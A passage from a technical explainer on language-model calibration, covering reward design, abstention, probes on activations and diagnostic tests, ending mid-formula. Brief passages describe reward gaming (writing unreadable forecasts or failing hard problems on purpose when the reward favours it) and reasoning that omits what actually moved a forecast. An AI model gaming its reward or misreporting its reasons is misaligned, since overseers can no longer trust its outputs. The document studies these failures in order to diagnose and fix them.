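where a larger β lets the reward change the model more. If "Freedom" scores one point more than "Love", its odds against "Love" rise by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and 20 at β = 3. Stronger optimisation therefore makes the inherited preference more pronounced. If a developer considers that preference an error, it is reward-fixable, because a scorer without it would stop reinforcing it.

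The people who compare responses can introduce biases as well. The usual model of their choices is that a rater prefers response A to response B with probability

1/(1 + exp(−b(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the true qualities of the responses and b measures how reliably the rater picks the better one. Developers normally use the same b for every comparison. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) simulates raters with cognitive biases and lowers b when the chosen response looks as if it appealed to one of them. At b = 0 the choice carries no information about quality, so the reward model learns nothing from that comparison.

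## Confidence on questions unlike those scored in training

A reward constrains a model's behaviour only on the questions it scores. On other questions, the model applies whatever rule it learned, and a rule that fits every training question can still fail on new ones. The game-playing agent, for example, kept running to the right after experimenters moved the coin. Similarly, a model can learn to keep its confidence close to its success rate on the training questions, a rule that fits those questions well but transfers badly to others.

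### When the base rate changes

Suppose a forecaster can't tell one question from another, and 28% of its training questions come true. Its best policy under the Brier score is to say 28% every time. It then meets a new set of questions, of which 60% come true. Its expected Brier score on them is

0.6 × (1 − 0.28)² + 0.4 × 0.28² = 0.342.

A forecaster that said 60% would score 0.240. The difference of about 0.10 is the square of the 32-point error. More training on the old questions would not help, because 28% is already the best answer for them.

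A forecaster that reads the evidence can make the same mistake. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an event are the base-rate odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Raising the base rate from 28% to 60% multiplies the base-rate odds by 3.9. If the same evidence is equally strong in both sets but the model still assumes the old base rate, all its forecast odds will be too low by that factor. Events it puts at 50% will happen 79% of the time, although its AUROC will not change.

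The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding only outcomes may encourage base-rate policies in some training setups. Current models can also have the wrong base rate without such training. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models judged scientific hypotheses, half of which the evidence supported. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked them fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than always saying 50%. Telling models to start from 50% helped somewhat. Training smaller models on a proper score helped more and also improved their ranking.

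Recalibrating a model after training can also fail when the questions change. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) fitted standard recalibration methods on other questions, then tested them on 3,208 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The methods made calibration worse. A small language model trained as the calibrator performed better.

### How far RLCR's calibration transfers

Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA with RLCR, then tested it on six other sets of questions. The average ECE on these was 0.40 before RL, 0.46 after training with the accuracy reward and 0.21 after RLCR. The accuracy reward made calibration slightly worse on questions it never scored. The RLCR model's ECE was less than half the accuracy-trained model's, but still seven times the 0.03 it reached on HotpotQA. The separate classifier had an ECE of 0.24 on the six sets, and a probe on the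 accuracy-trained model had an ECE of 0.38.

| Test questions | Accuracy, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR | ECE, RLCR | ECE, accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 41.5% | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 86.3% | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
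| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| HotpotQA (used in training) | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

RLCR's calibration error (ECE) is smallest on TriviaQA, where accuracy is close to that on HotpotQA, and largest on the hardest set, SimpleQA, and the easiest, CommonsenseQA. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but accuracy limits how much of each is possible. Accuracy on SimpleQA was 12%, so most of the 0.34 error must be overconfidence. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 91%, so most of the 0.30 error must be underconfidence. If all of the error on each set was in that direction, the model's average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of only about 15 points, compared with 79 points in accuracy.

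This looks like a base-rate shift. The model kept most of its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.68 on the six sets, though it ranked them poorly on GPQA. On CommonsenseQA, RLCR's Brier score was 0.17, while stating 91% confidence in every answer would have scored a better 0.08. Recalibrating on labelled questions from the new set could correct much of the miscalibration, but a developer who has such questions could also have trained on them.

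The second-to-last row also shows why a single test set can mislead. The accuracy-trained model stated 85% to 100% confidence on everything. It looks well calibrated on one set because about 90% of its answers there were right, but its ECE on SimpleQA is 0.88.

RLCR also helped other models. On the same six sets, OLMo-2 had an ECE of 0.20 with RLCR and 0.48 with the accuracy reward, while Qwen3-8B had 0.17 and 0.29. Qwen3-8B's ECE on HotpotQA itself was 0.23, so the change of questions doesn't account for all of the remaining error. Damani and colleagues suggest longer training on more varied data, and if that works, the error is training-fixable.

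### Confidences that sum to more than one

If only one answer to a question can be right, the probabilities of the different answers can't sum to more than 1. Damani and colleagues sampled many responses to each question, averaged the confidence stated for each distinct answer and added up the averages. If a model gives one name at 70% confidence in some samples and another at 60% in the others, the sum is 1.3.

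On HotpotQA, the sums of the RLCR model's confidences in rival answers clustered around 1. On other datasets they exceeded 1, though by less than after training with the accuracy reward. RLCR's reward scores each answer separately, without comparing confidences across rival answers. Honest confidences in rival answers would not add up to more than 1, so a higher sum reveals an error even when nobody knows the right answer. A sum within the limit doesn't show that the confidences are accurate, because a model could give 90% to a wrong answer and 10% to the right one.

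### Warm-up training and its side effects

Damani and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics with RLCR, and its ECE on five non-mathematical datasets was 0.25. In another version, they added a short stage of supervised training before RL, in which the model learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's analyses of what might be wrong with 500 of the pretrained model's solutions. The ECE on the non-mathematical datasets fell to 0.18, but accuracy also fell, from 50.9% to 43.8%.

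In its responses, the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. It had learned from mathematics problems that answers are numbers. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, with an ECE of 0.21. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from a formatting habit carried over to questions where it made no sense.

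A different warm-up seems to avoid this problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models state only a few confidence values, so RL has little variety to reinforce. Its supervised stage therefore uses target confidences spread evenly across the range. Across five RL methods and 16 benchmarks, some outside mathematics, models that began with this stage had better calibration and discrimination than those that didn't, and were no less accurate.

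### Questions that a model should not answer

A model cannot answer some questions. For example, someone might ask how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without saying how much the dog weighs. Training with the accuracy reward uses only questions with known answers, so it never rewards a model for noticing that a question can't be answered.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on *AbstentionBench*, which mixes over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets with answerable ones. The unanswerable questions leave out necessary details, rest on a false premise, or concern unknown, outdated or subjective matters. A judge model marked whether each response abstained, which included pointing out the problem or answering only in part. Its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

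Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Two models tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even in mathematics, where their accuracy had improved. Letting one of them reason at greater length raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

These two models had learned to reason by imitating other models' reasoning, so they don't isolate the effect of RL. The Tülu 3 models allow a closer test because their developers published a version from each stage of training. Supervised training and preference training improved abstention on most kinds of question, and RL on checkable answers then reduced it. But on questions with missing details, abstention fell most during supervised training, possibly because the training data contained few such questions.

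The problem persists in models newer than those in AbstentionBench. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) altered questions about images and documents to make them unanswerable. With an ordinary prompt, three frontier models still answered nearly all of them. A very strong instruction to abstain raised correct handling of these questions from 1% to 41%, so the models could recognise many of them as unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues had also found that a suitable prompt helps models abstain.

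### Training abstention on mathematics

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained models to abstain by rewarding abstention directly. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns a fixed amount c between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer earns 0. The model should therefore abstain when its confidence is below c. The penalties for wrong answers described earlier also set a confidence threshold.

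Standard RL algorithms often failed to learn this and ended up abstaining on everything. Once a model abstains 99.9% of the time, over 99% of groups of eight contain nothing but abstentions and so carry no signal. Arora and colleagues instead maximised

(1 − c) log(chance of a right answer) + c log(1 − chance of a wrong answer).

The logarithm strongly reinforces right answers when they are rare. If the chance of a right answer rises from 1% to 2%, the average reward barely moves, but the logarithm rises by 0.69. However, the logarithm also changes the best policy. If c = 0.8 and every attempt at a question has a 5% chance of being right, the best policy under the original reward is never to answer, while the new objective is highest when the model answers about 21% of the time. The new objective therefore keeps the model trying, but it also leads to some bad guesses.

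Qwen3 models were trained on mathematics problems with five settings of c, each paired with a different instruction, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On AIME problems, moving from the boldest setting to the most cautious reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The 4-billion-parameter model was then tested on AbstentionBench, which covers subjects such as history and medicine. Its F1 score, which balances missed abstentions against needless ones, rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. An ordinary instruction-trained model of the same size scored 0.590.

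Every training problem had an answer, so the model had learned to abstain only on problems that were too hard for it, but it also abstained on problems that nobody could answer. Part of the rise may come from the wording of the instructions, since a cautious prompt helps untrained models too. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding shorter reasoning also indirectly makes models abstain more on questions with missing details.

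### Seven measures of truth-seeking

The abstention results raise the question of how much one good reasoning habit promotes others. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme for safety research, defines a model as truth-seeking if it can question its own beliefs by reasoning. It identifies seven ways a model can fall short and describes attempts to measure each.

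| Failure | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Hiding conceptual confusion | Judge model that stages a debate |
| Avoiding unwelcome conclusions | The same judge |
| Repeating common wisdom | The same judge |
| Confirmation bias | Whether starting beliefs predict the direction of later changes |
| Sycophancy within the reasoning | Whether considerations disappear after a user states an opinion |
| Inconsistent beliefs | How well another model predicts an answer from the model's other answers |
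| Vague claims that predict nothing | How much a response helps another model predict outside information |

The last measure failed because it did not correlate with a standard ranking of models by user preference. The judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.595 on a set of hard conceptual questions, but according to the study, this agreement might not hold after training against the judge.

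A model can be tested for confirmation bias without knowing the correct answers. If it reasons well, the average of its later beliefs should equal its starting belief, because any change it could foresee should already be part of that belief. Suppose a model's beliefs of 70% move to 76% on average as it reasons, and its beliefs of 30% move to 24%. These changes are predictable, and they lean toward what the model already thought. However, if 76% of the claims it first put at 70% are true, the reasoning has corrected an initial error and is not at fault.

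Training on one measure significantly improved another for only two pairs of measures: on conceptual questions, training for consistency reduced confusion, and on forecasting questions, training for accuracy improved consistency. Outside the conditions used in training, training was useless or harmful about half the time, and no training setup improved accuracy on forecasting questions. Accuracy in forecasting was also uncorrelated with accuracy in predicting academic reviews across prompts.

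Three interventions worked in narrower ways:

- RL with the Brier score improved both calibration and resolution on forecasting questions, more than supervised training did. It also made the model somewhat more willing to state unwelcome conclusions.
- A "reasoning coverage" reward paid the model for mentioning the considerations in a human-written answer, without penalising extra ones or a different conclusion. It produced large gains on other domains and measures, mainly because the model learned to use much longer reasoning. It seemed to make the model better at listing considerations without clearly improving its judgement.
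- A method without training had the model answer many questions, then answer each one again with its other answers in view. This also reduced the avoidance of unwelcome conclusions.

Training with the coverage reward and then the Brier score worked poorly, although the coverage reward teaches a model to find considerations and the Brier score teaches it to weigh them. The study is preliminary by its own description, and several of its measures depend on judge models. Even so, it gives no reason to expect a well-calibrated forecaster to reason well about philosophy too.

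### Questions that have no answer key

Developers cannot reward a model for correctly answering a question such as whether moral facts exist. The outcome of a forecast for 2060 will come too late to train on. For both kinds of question, developers can only train the model on other questions and hope that what it learns carries over.

Base rates also shift in long-range forecasts. An event with a 2% chance of happening each year has a 45% chance of happening within thirty years. A model trained on questions that resolve within months can do well by assuming that little will change, but that assumption would make its forecasts for 2060 badly wrong.

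Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) argues for training on checkable tasks anyway. Developers can generate and resolve large numbers of forecasting questions. They could also train a capable model only on old text, then test its long-range forecasts against known outcomes. Forethought expects models to have already gained some understanding of fields such as strategy and policy from pretraining, so part of the improvement would come from getting them to use it. It also proposes experiments on which kinds of argument lead people to the truth, since those methods could apply to questions without known answers.

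The essay *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* argues that RL on checkable answers could narrow the range of ideas a model produces and make its writing harder to follow. Such training also favours giving an answer over saying "it depends" or "the question is confused", which are often the right responses in philosophy. The essay notes that OpenAI's o3 invented answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor o1. Having a model judge philosophical quality would not solve the problem, because training would pull answers toward the judge model's existing positions.

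The essay also gives reasons for doubt. Preference training narrows a model's output before RL on checkable answers begins, and some of the lost variety comes back with more samples or a different prompt. Research also requires keeping a long argument coherent and checking its steps, and RL made models good at that.

The essay proposes settling the matter by comparing versions of one model from before and after each stage of training. The test would include trick questions such as "why did Gödel prove that arithmetic is inconsistent?" (he didn't). AbstentionBench comes close to such a test, since it includes moral dilemmas and questions with false premises, and the Tülu models abstained less on it after RL. Arora and colleagues also used RL on checkable problems, but their reward gave credit for abstaining, and their model abstained more. This evidence counts against the accuracy reward more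 than against checkable tasks in general, and it concerns only how readily a model leaves a question open. Whether a model has good ideas about such questions is much harder to measure, and neither side has strong evidence on it.

### How well calibrated the strongest models are

On questions about current events that resolve within months, the best AI forecasting systems of late 2026 are about as accurate as the best human forecasters. The most direct comparison is a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Humans still took the four highest individual places in the summer 2026 tournament.

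ForecastBench, another live benchmark, gives a similar result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison adjusts for question difficulty. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), Good Judgment objects to this comparison and adds that developers now know what kinds of question to expect. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but both points are fair. The first doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournament, where humans and bots answered the same questions.

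Tournament scores combine calibration with discrimination, and many of the leading entries search for news and pool forecasts from several models. They therefore say little about the confidence that a single model states in a chat. Direct measurements of that mostly concern models slightly older than the newest ones:

- In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), models predicted whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. Average forecasts ranged from 66% for Claude to 71% for GPT-5.5, while 75% of the trials were completed. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini had Brier scores of 0.101 to 0.130, far better than the base rate's 0.193, though some of this may be memory of the outcomes. DeepSeek said exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of trials and scored 0.223, which recalibration improved to 0.148.
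- *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small open model to search for evidence and forecast. Its ECE on 265 held-out questions fell from 0.185 to 0.128, lower than that of every frontier model tested, including Claude Opus 4.5. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an ECE of about 0.06 by chance.

A newer model can be less cautious about facts than its predecessor. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

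The calibration of a strong model therefore depends heavily on the kind of question. Its calibration errors average a few points for cancer trials, but on scientific hypotheses they are large enough to cancel the benefit of ranking the hypotheses well. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers the central open problem to be how quickly performance declines when models that succeed on traditional questions face other kinds. One example is a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. If they lose, the forecast can't be scored.

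## Confidence information the model holds but does not state

A model's activations, the numbers each layer of the network computes while producing an answer, may carry information about whether the answer is right that the model's stated confidence leaves out. If so, part of the model's miscalibration is misreporting, and the remedy is to get the model to state an estimate it already has. Otherwise the model has no better estimate to report and must first learn to judge its answers.

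### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that estimates the chance of a correct answer from the activations. To train one, researchers have the model answer several thousand questions with known answers, save the activations from one layer, and label each answer right or wrong. The simplest probe averages the activations over the tokens of the prompt and the reasoning, which gives a single list of numbers h. It then computes

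z = w · h + b and p = 1/(1 + e^−z),

where w gives each activation a weight and b is a constant. This is logistic regression with thousands of measurements instead of one. Training adjusts only w and b, to get the best log score against the labels, and leaves the model itself unchanged. On a new question, p is the probe's estimate that the answer is right.

Because the log score is proper, a well-fitted probe should be roughly calibrated on questions like those in its training set. A model's stated confidence has not been fitted this way unless a developer trained or recalibrated it on similar questions, so comparing the two tends to favor the probe.

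### Probes on forecasting models

In experiments from July 2026, researchers trained probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model built to forecast news events. They sampled ten answers to each of 302 held-out questions from OpenForesight. The model's stated confidence was nearly accurate below 50% and too high above it. Answers given with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those given with 75% confidence were right 44% of the time. The researchers then repeated the comparison on two GLM models not tuned for this forecasting task.

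| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

The probe's ECE on Eternis may be as low as this test can measure. The ten answers to each question tend to be right or wrong together, so the 3,020 answers carry only as much information as a much smaller number of independent ones, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster could have an ECE of 0.02 to 0.06 by chance. The measured ECE is also biased slightly low, because the researchers seem to have chosen the probe's layer using results on the test questions. They used separate validation questions for the GLM models.

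On Eternis, the probe and the model's stated confidence rank answers equally well. Replacing 93% with 70% and 75% with 44%, while leaving the low values alone, would remove most of the overconfidence without any access to the activations. The researchers compared the probe only with the unadjusted confidence values. Their result therefore shows that the Eternis model's stated confidence is on the wrong scale, but it is little evidence that the activations hold information the stated confidence lacks. The two signals could still contain different information despite having the same AUROC, in which case combining them would rank answers better than either does alone.

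GLM-4.5-Air is better evidence for unstated information, because its probe also ranks answers better than its stated confidence does, and recalibration with an increasing function can't improve a ranking. The model sometimes wrote a probability partway through its reasoning, which the probe could have picked up, but when the researchers removed those cases, the probe still led by 0.11 in AUROC. On GLM-4.7-Flash, they had to discard most of the answers to rule out a similar leak, and the lead fell to 0.055 and was no longer statistically significant.

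They also trained probes on Qwen3-8B for mathematics and tested them on problems from the AIME and the easier AMC competitions, which the probes had not seen in training. The probe had an AUROC of 0.894, against 0.752 for the best alternative, the probability of the tokens in the response. Its ECE was 0.083, against 0.270 for recalibrated token probabilities. After training with DCPO, the method that rewards reasoning and confidence separately, the probe still discriminated better than token probabilities (0.929 against 0.865), but recalibrated stated confidence now had the lowest ECE, at 0.125 against the probe's 0.143. A developer would do better with the probe when deciding which answers to check, but might not need it to get an accurate percentage.

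### The reward behind the Eternis forecaster

There is only indirect evidence of how Eternis trained its model, so it is unclear whether the model's overconfidence persisted despite a correct reward. Chandak and colleagues trained their own forecaster, OpenForecaster 8B, from the same base model and on the same questions, using the sum of the accuracy reward and RLCR's reward. Eternis could have used that sum, RLCR's reward alone, or something else.

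OpenForesight's prompt states that the model will receive −(1 − q)² for a right answer at confidence q and −1 − q² for a wrong one. Adding 1 to both gives RLCR's reward exactly. The prompt therefore described a correct incentive, yet the model stated 93% confidence in answers that were right 70% of the time. Under that scoring rule, the 23 extra points lowered its score by an average of 0.053 per answer. But describing a score in a prompt does not change the model's parameters, and Kalai and colleagues' results with stated penalties suggest that models respond only weakly to such descriptions.

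If Eternis trained with a proper score of this kind, the score failed to remove the overconfidence, perhaps because training stopped early. If it trained on accuracy alone, changing the reward may fix the error. The experiment can't distinguish these cases. Nor can the mathematics experiment, because DCPO's confidence reward isn't proper. A cleaner test would be to train a probe on a model trained with RLCR and check whether the probe still beats the recalibrated confidence.

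### Forced answers

The overconfidence might come from the reasoning, which could make a model more certain of an answer than it should be. The researchers tested this on what appears to be a 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster. They inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of the response so that the model had to answer immediately, then compared the results with ordinary responses to the same questions.

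The average confidence on each question was nearly the same whether or not the model reasoned first, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and no general shift up or down. The forced answer, given without reasoning, matched the model's most common reasoned answer on 67% of the questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led to the right answer in only 4% of cases, the same wrong answer in 72%, and a different wrong answer in about a quarter.

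The researchers also extracted the model's most probable candidate answers before any reasoning. When the forced answer was wrong, the right one was usually not among them. A missing answer may still have a tiny probability, but these are mostly errors of ignorance, where no better way of reading the model's activations would produce the right answer.

Not knowing the answer doesn't explain the overconfidence, though, because a forecaster who doesn't know can still report low confidence. In one set of tests, the 8-billion-parameter model was right about 37% of the time but stated an average confidence of about 50%. A better reward can correct the stated confidence, but lowering the average to 37% wouldn't fix any wrong answers. More evidence would help with those, and a reward can't supply it. The same model was right on 86% to 94% of the questions whose news articles mentioned the right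 answer, and on 26% to 33% of the others.

The forced answers also indicated when the model was more likely to be wrong. The researchers sorted questions into thirds by how widely the model's probability was spread over the candidate answers. After reasoning, the model was right on 56% of questions in the third with the least spread, 39% in the middle third and 13% in the third with the most. A program that used this spread to decide when to skip the reasoning saved 30% to 47% of the generated tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy. Stated confidence was less useful for that decision because it reflected how hard a question was rather than whether reasoning would change the answer.

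### Evidence that moves a forecast without appearing in the reasoning

A model's written reasoning can also leave out some of what influenced its forecast. The researchers removed one news article at a time from the Eternis model's prompts, 1,303 times in total. In 460 cases, the stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would between two samples for the same prompt. In 78.5% of these 107 cases, a probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the stated probability.

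The 23% is probably too high as an estimate of hidden influence. Each probability was an average of only three samples, so some of the 5-point shifts could be chance. The researchers also measured changes in reasoning by word and character overlap, which can miss a change to one important sentence. When they inserted a misleading article, the model followed and cited it on 81% of questions, and followed it without mentioning it on 2.5%. But a reader still can't tell from the model's reasoning how much each real article influenced its answer.

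### Confidence in the model's own answers

The confidence a model states can change even when the question and answer stay the same. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, an answer to a multiple-choice question and asked how likely it was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's message. They tested all four options for each question both ways.

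Confidence was measured in three ways: the probability of the word "true" when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct, a written percentage, and a phrase ranging from "very low" to "very high".

| Measure | Extra confidence in own answers, in points | Increase in ECE | The same extra confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 0.098 | 7.6 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 0.179 | 11.2 |
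| Phrase | 26.8 | 0.261 | 22.2 |

The gap varied widely between models. With percentages, it was 1.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 35 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. A model's confidences in the four options should sum to 100%, but the sums averaged roughly 198% to 315%, depending on the measure, when the answers appeared as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they came from the user.

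Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use "ownership bias" to describe a model's higher confidence in an answer when it appears in the model's own turn rather than the user's. They attribute it to the model treating an answer in its own turn as one it must have had grounds for, since otherwise it would have given a different one. They contrast this with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, which would have raised confidence in the user's answers instead.

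In ordinary use, treating an answer as more likely to be right because it appears in the model's own turn would be partly justified. If a model picks the right option 75% of the time, its answer is more likely to be right than an option chosen at random, which is right 25% of the time. The experiment broke that connection by placing every option in the model's turn, including the ones it would have rejected. Planted options can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appeared on an open-ended version of the same questions. There, confidence was 8 to 20 points higher when the answers appeared as the model's own, and the ECE was 0.06 to 0.18 higher.

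The wording also differed slightly. When asking for percentages, one prompt used "your answer" and the other used "the answer", so the prompts differed in more than where the answer appeared in the conversation.

The proposed remedy is to move the model's answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence. This takes no training, and it lowered the ECE on average under every measure. For percentages and phrases, however, the ECE fell by almost exactly as much as average confidence did. Lowering every confidence by the same amount would have a similar effect on a model that is overconfident throughout. These figures are therefore not evidence that the remedy makes a model better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which would be the sign of a hidden and better estimate.

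Post-training worsened calibration more than the conversation format did. The probability that the pretrained 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 assigned to "true" had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.043. The ECE was 0.240 in the instruction-tuned version, and 0.318 when the prompt also used the conversation format. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that pretrained models are usually well calibrated. RLCR would work against the bias directly, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not vary the reward.

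### Whether the model knows what a probe can read

A probe can predict a model's errors by learning which subjects are hard for the model, much as a teacher can predict which exam questions a class will fail. The activations describe each question in great detail, and the labels mark which questions the model tends to miss. A successful probe therefore does not establish that the model knows when it is wrong and fails to admit it, since the probe may detect information that the model does not use to judge its own answers.

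A probe can separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well by detecting only how difficult the problems are. Suppose half of the problems come from an easy competition, on which a model is right 70% of the time, and half from a hard one, on which it is right 30% of the time. A probe that detects only which competition a problem comes from will rank a random right answer above a random wrong one with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and tie with probability 0.42. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70, although it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either competition. The mathematics test above mixed AIME and AMC problems, so some of the probe's success there may come from detecting difficulty.

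On the Eternis model, question difficulty seems to explain nearly all of the probe's performance. A probe that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, had an AUROC of about 0.76, the same as one that read them after the reasoning. The activations at the end of the prompt are identical for all ten samples, so the earlier probe gives every answer to a question the same estimate and can't detect that a particular answer is wrong. It may detect little more than whether the articles mention a likely answer, which a separate program could check by reading the prompt.

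In the mathematics experiment, control probes trained on random labels or shuffled activations performed at chance, so the real probes had detected a genuine pattern. Reasoning length did not explain the result on GLM-4.5-Air, but neither control accounts for difficulty.

Comparing a model's answers to the same question would show whether a probe detects more than the question's difficulty. If a model answers a question ten times and is right four times, the difficulty is the same for all ten answers, so a probe that detects only difficulty has an AUROC of 0.5 within the group. A higher AUROC must come from information about the particular answer or the reasoning behind it.

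Another control trains a classifier on the same labels as the probe but without access to the activations. Damani and colleagues' separate classifier, which judged another model's answers, was of this kind. If such a classifier matches the probe, the activations hold no special information about the model's own reliability. The comparison should also include the model's stated confidence, recalibrated on the same labels, because otherwise any gain from the labelled data would be attributed to the activations.

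A probe that has learned how hard familiar topics are should also do worse on unfamiliar ones. On two sets of questions from other news sources, the Eternis probe still beat stated confidence in ECE, by 0.064 to 0.089 on sports and 0.140 to 0.178 on Al Jazeera's news. But on new kinds of questions, Damani and colleagues' probe was much worse calibrated than the RLCR model's stated confidence.

Even a probe that passed all these controls would show only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers can add a multiple of w to the activations, which raises the probe's estimate while the question and the answer stay the same. If the stated confidence rises too, the model probably uses that quantity when it writes the number, and the distortion comes later. If it doesn't, the information may be a by-product that doesn't affect the stated number. A developer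 could still train the model to state the probe's estimate as its confidence, though such training might alter the activations that the probe reads.

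## Tests that separate errors a reward can fix from the rest

A developer who finds a persistent error can learn much about its source before retraining the model. The tests below are ordered from least to most expensive, starting with a calculation, then tests on the finished model, and finally retraining. Most of them need questions that have known answers and were not used in training. The developer should fit any correction on half of these questions and score it on the other half.

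### Calculating what the reward favours

The developer writes down the reward exactly as the training program computes it, then compares the expected reward for the error with that for the correct behaviour. If the reward for the error is at least as high, the reward can explain the error, and the remedy is to change the reward. For example, the accuracy reward does not penalise a model for writing "99%" beside every answer. If the reward for the error is lower, the reward already discourages it, and the cause is probably the algorithm, the data, the model or the length of training.

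The calculation has to include details that a paper's formula may omit. Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score, and the scoring program gives 0 to any forecast it can't read. A readable forecast earns less than 0 unless it is both certain and correct, so the best policy is to write unreadable forecasts.

A reward can favor an error that the model doesn't learn in training. With the doubled Brier term on BigMath, failing hard problems on purpose should have earned a higher reward, yet accuracy on those problems hardly changed. The training algorithm can also move a model away from the calculated optimum, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does. A small simulation can detect this with very little compute. Bereket and Leskovec reproduced the overconfidence that GRPO causes using a table of 99 probabilities and no language model.

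### Recalibrating, then changing the questions

Like the post-processing gap, the improvement from recalibration estimates how much of the loss comes from the scale of the stated probabilities. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, isotonic regression lowered Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129 on 1,614 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket. Its ECE fell from 0.104 to 0.038, while its AUROC stayed at 0.72. Most of the miscalibration therefore came from the scale of the probabilities, which training with a proper score should be able to correct.

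If recalibration hardly improves a poor Brier score, the model can't tell likely events from unlikely ones well enough, and the later tests matter more. But the gain can also be small because opposite errors cancel out, so the developer should repeat the test within groups identifiable from the prompt.

The next test applies the same model to new kinds of questions. If the ECE rises but the AUROC stays about the same, the base rate or the difficulty has probably changed, and recalibrating on a few hundred labelled questions of the new kind should remove most of the added calibration error. If the AUROC falls too, the model has not learned to judge such questions, and training should include them. Results from a single new set can be misleading, as they were on CommonsenseQA for the accuracy-trained model, so the developer needs both easier and harder sets.

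### Averaging many samples

Averaging n independent samples of a forecast divides its variance by n and leaves its bias unchanged. A large improvement from averaging therefore suggests that much of the error is noise, which averaging can reduce without any training.

In the same study, averaging ten forecasts from Qwen3-32B lowered its Brier score from 0.158 to 0.143, and averaging three from Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its score from 0.146 to 0.143. Qwen's score fell more mainly because its forecasts were noisier. The number of samples explains little of the difference, since averaging three independent samples already removes two-thirds of the variance.

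Averaging misses noise that all the samples share, such as the same reaction to an irrelevant detail in an article. Varying the question's wording and the choice of articles between samples exposes more of this noise.

When the model gives answers instead of probabilities, the equivalent of averaging is a majority vote, and more votes can make the result worse. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, give the condition. Let p be the chance that a sample is right, and κ the share of wrong samples that agree on the most common wrong answer. With enough samples, the vote is right if

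p − κ(1 − p)

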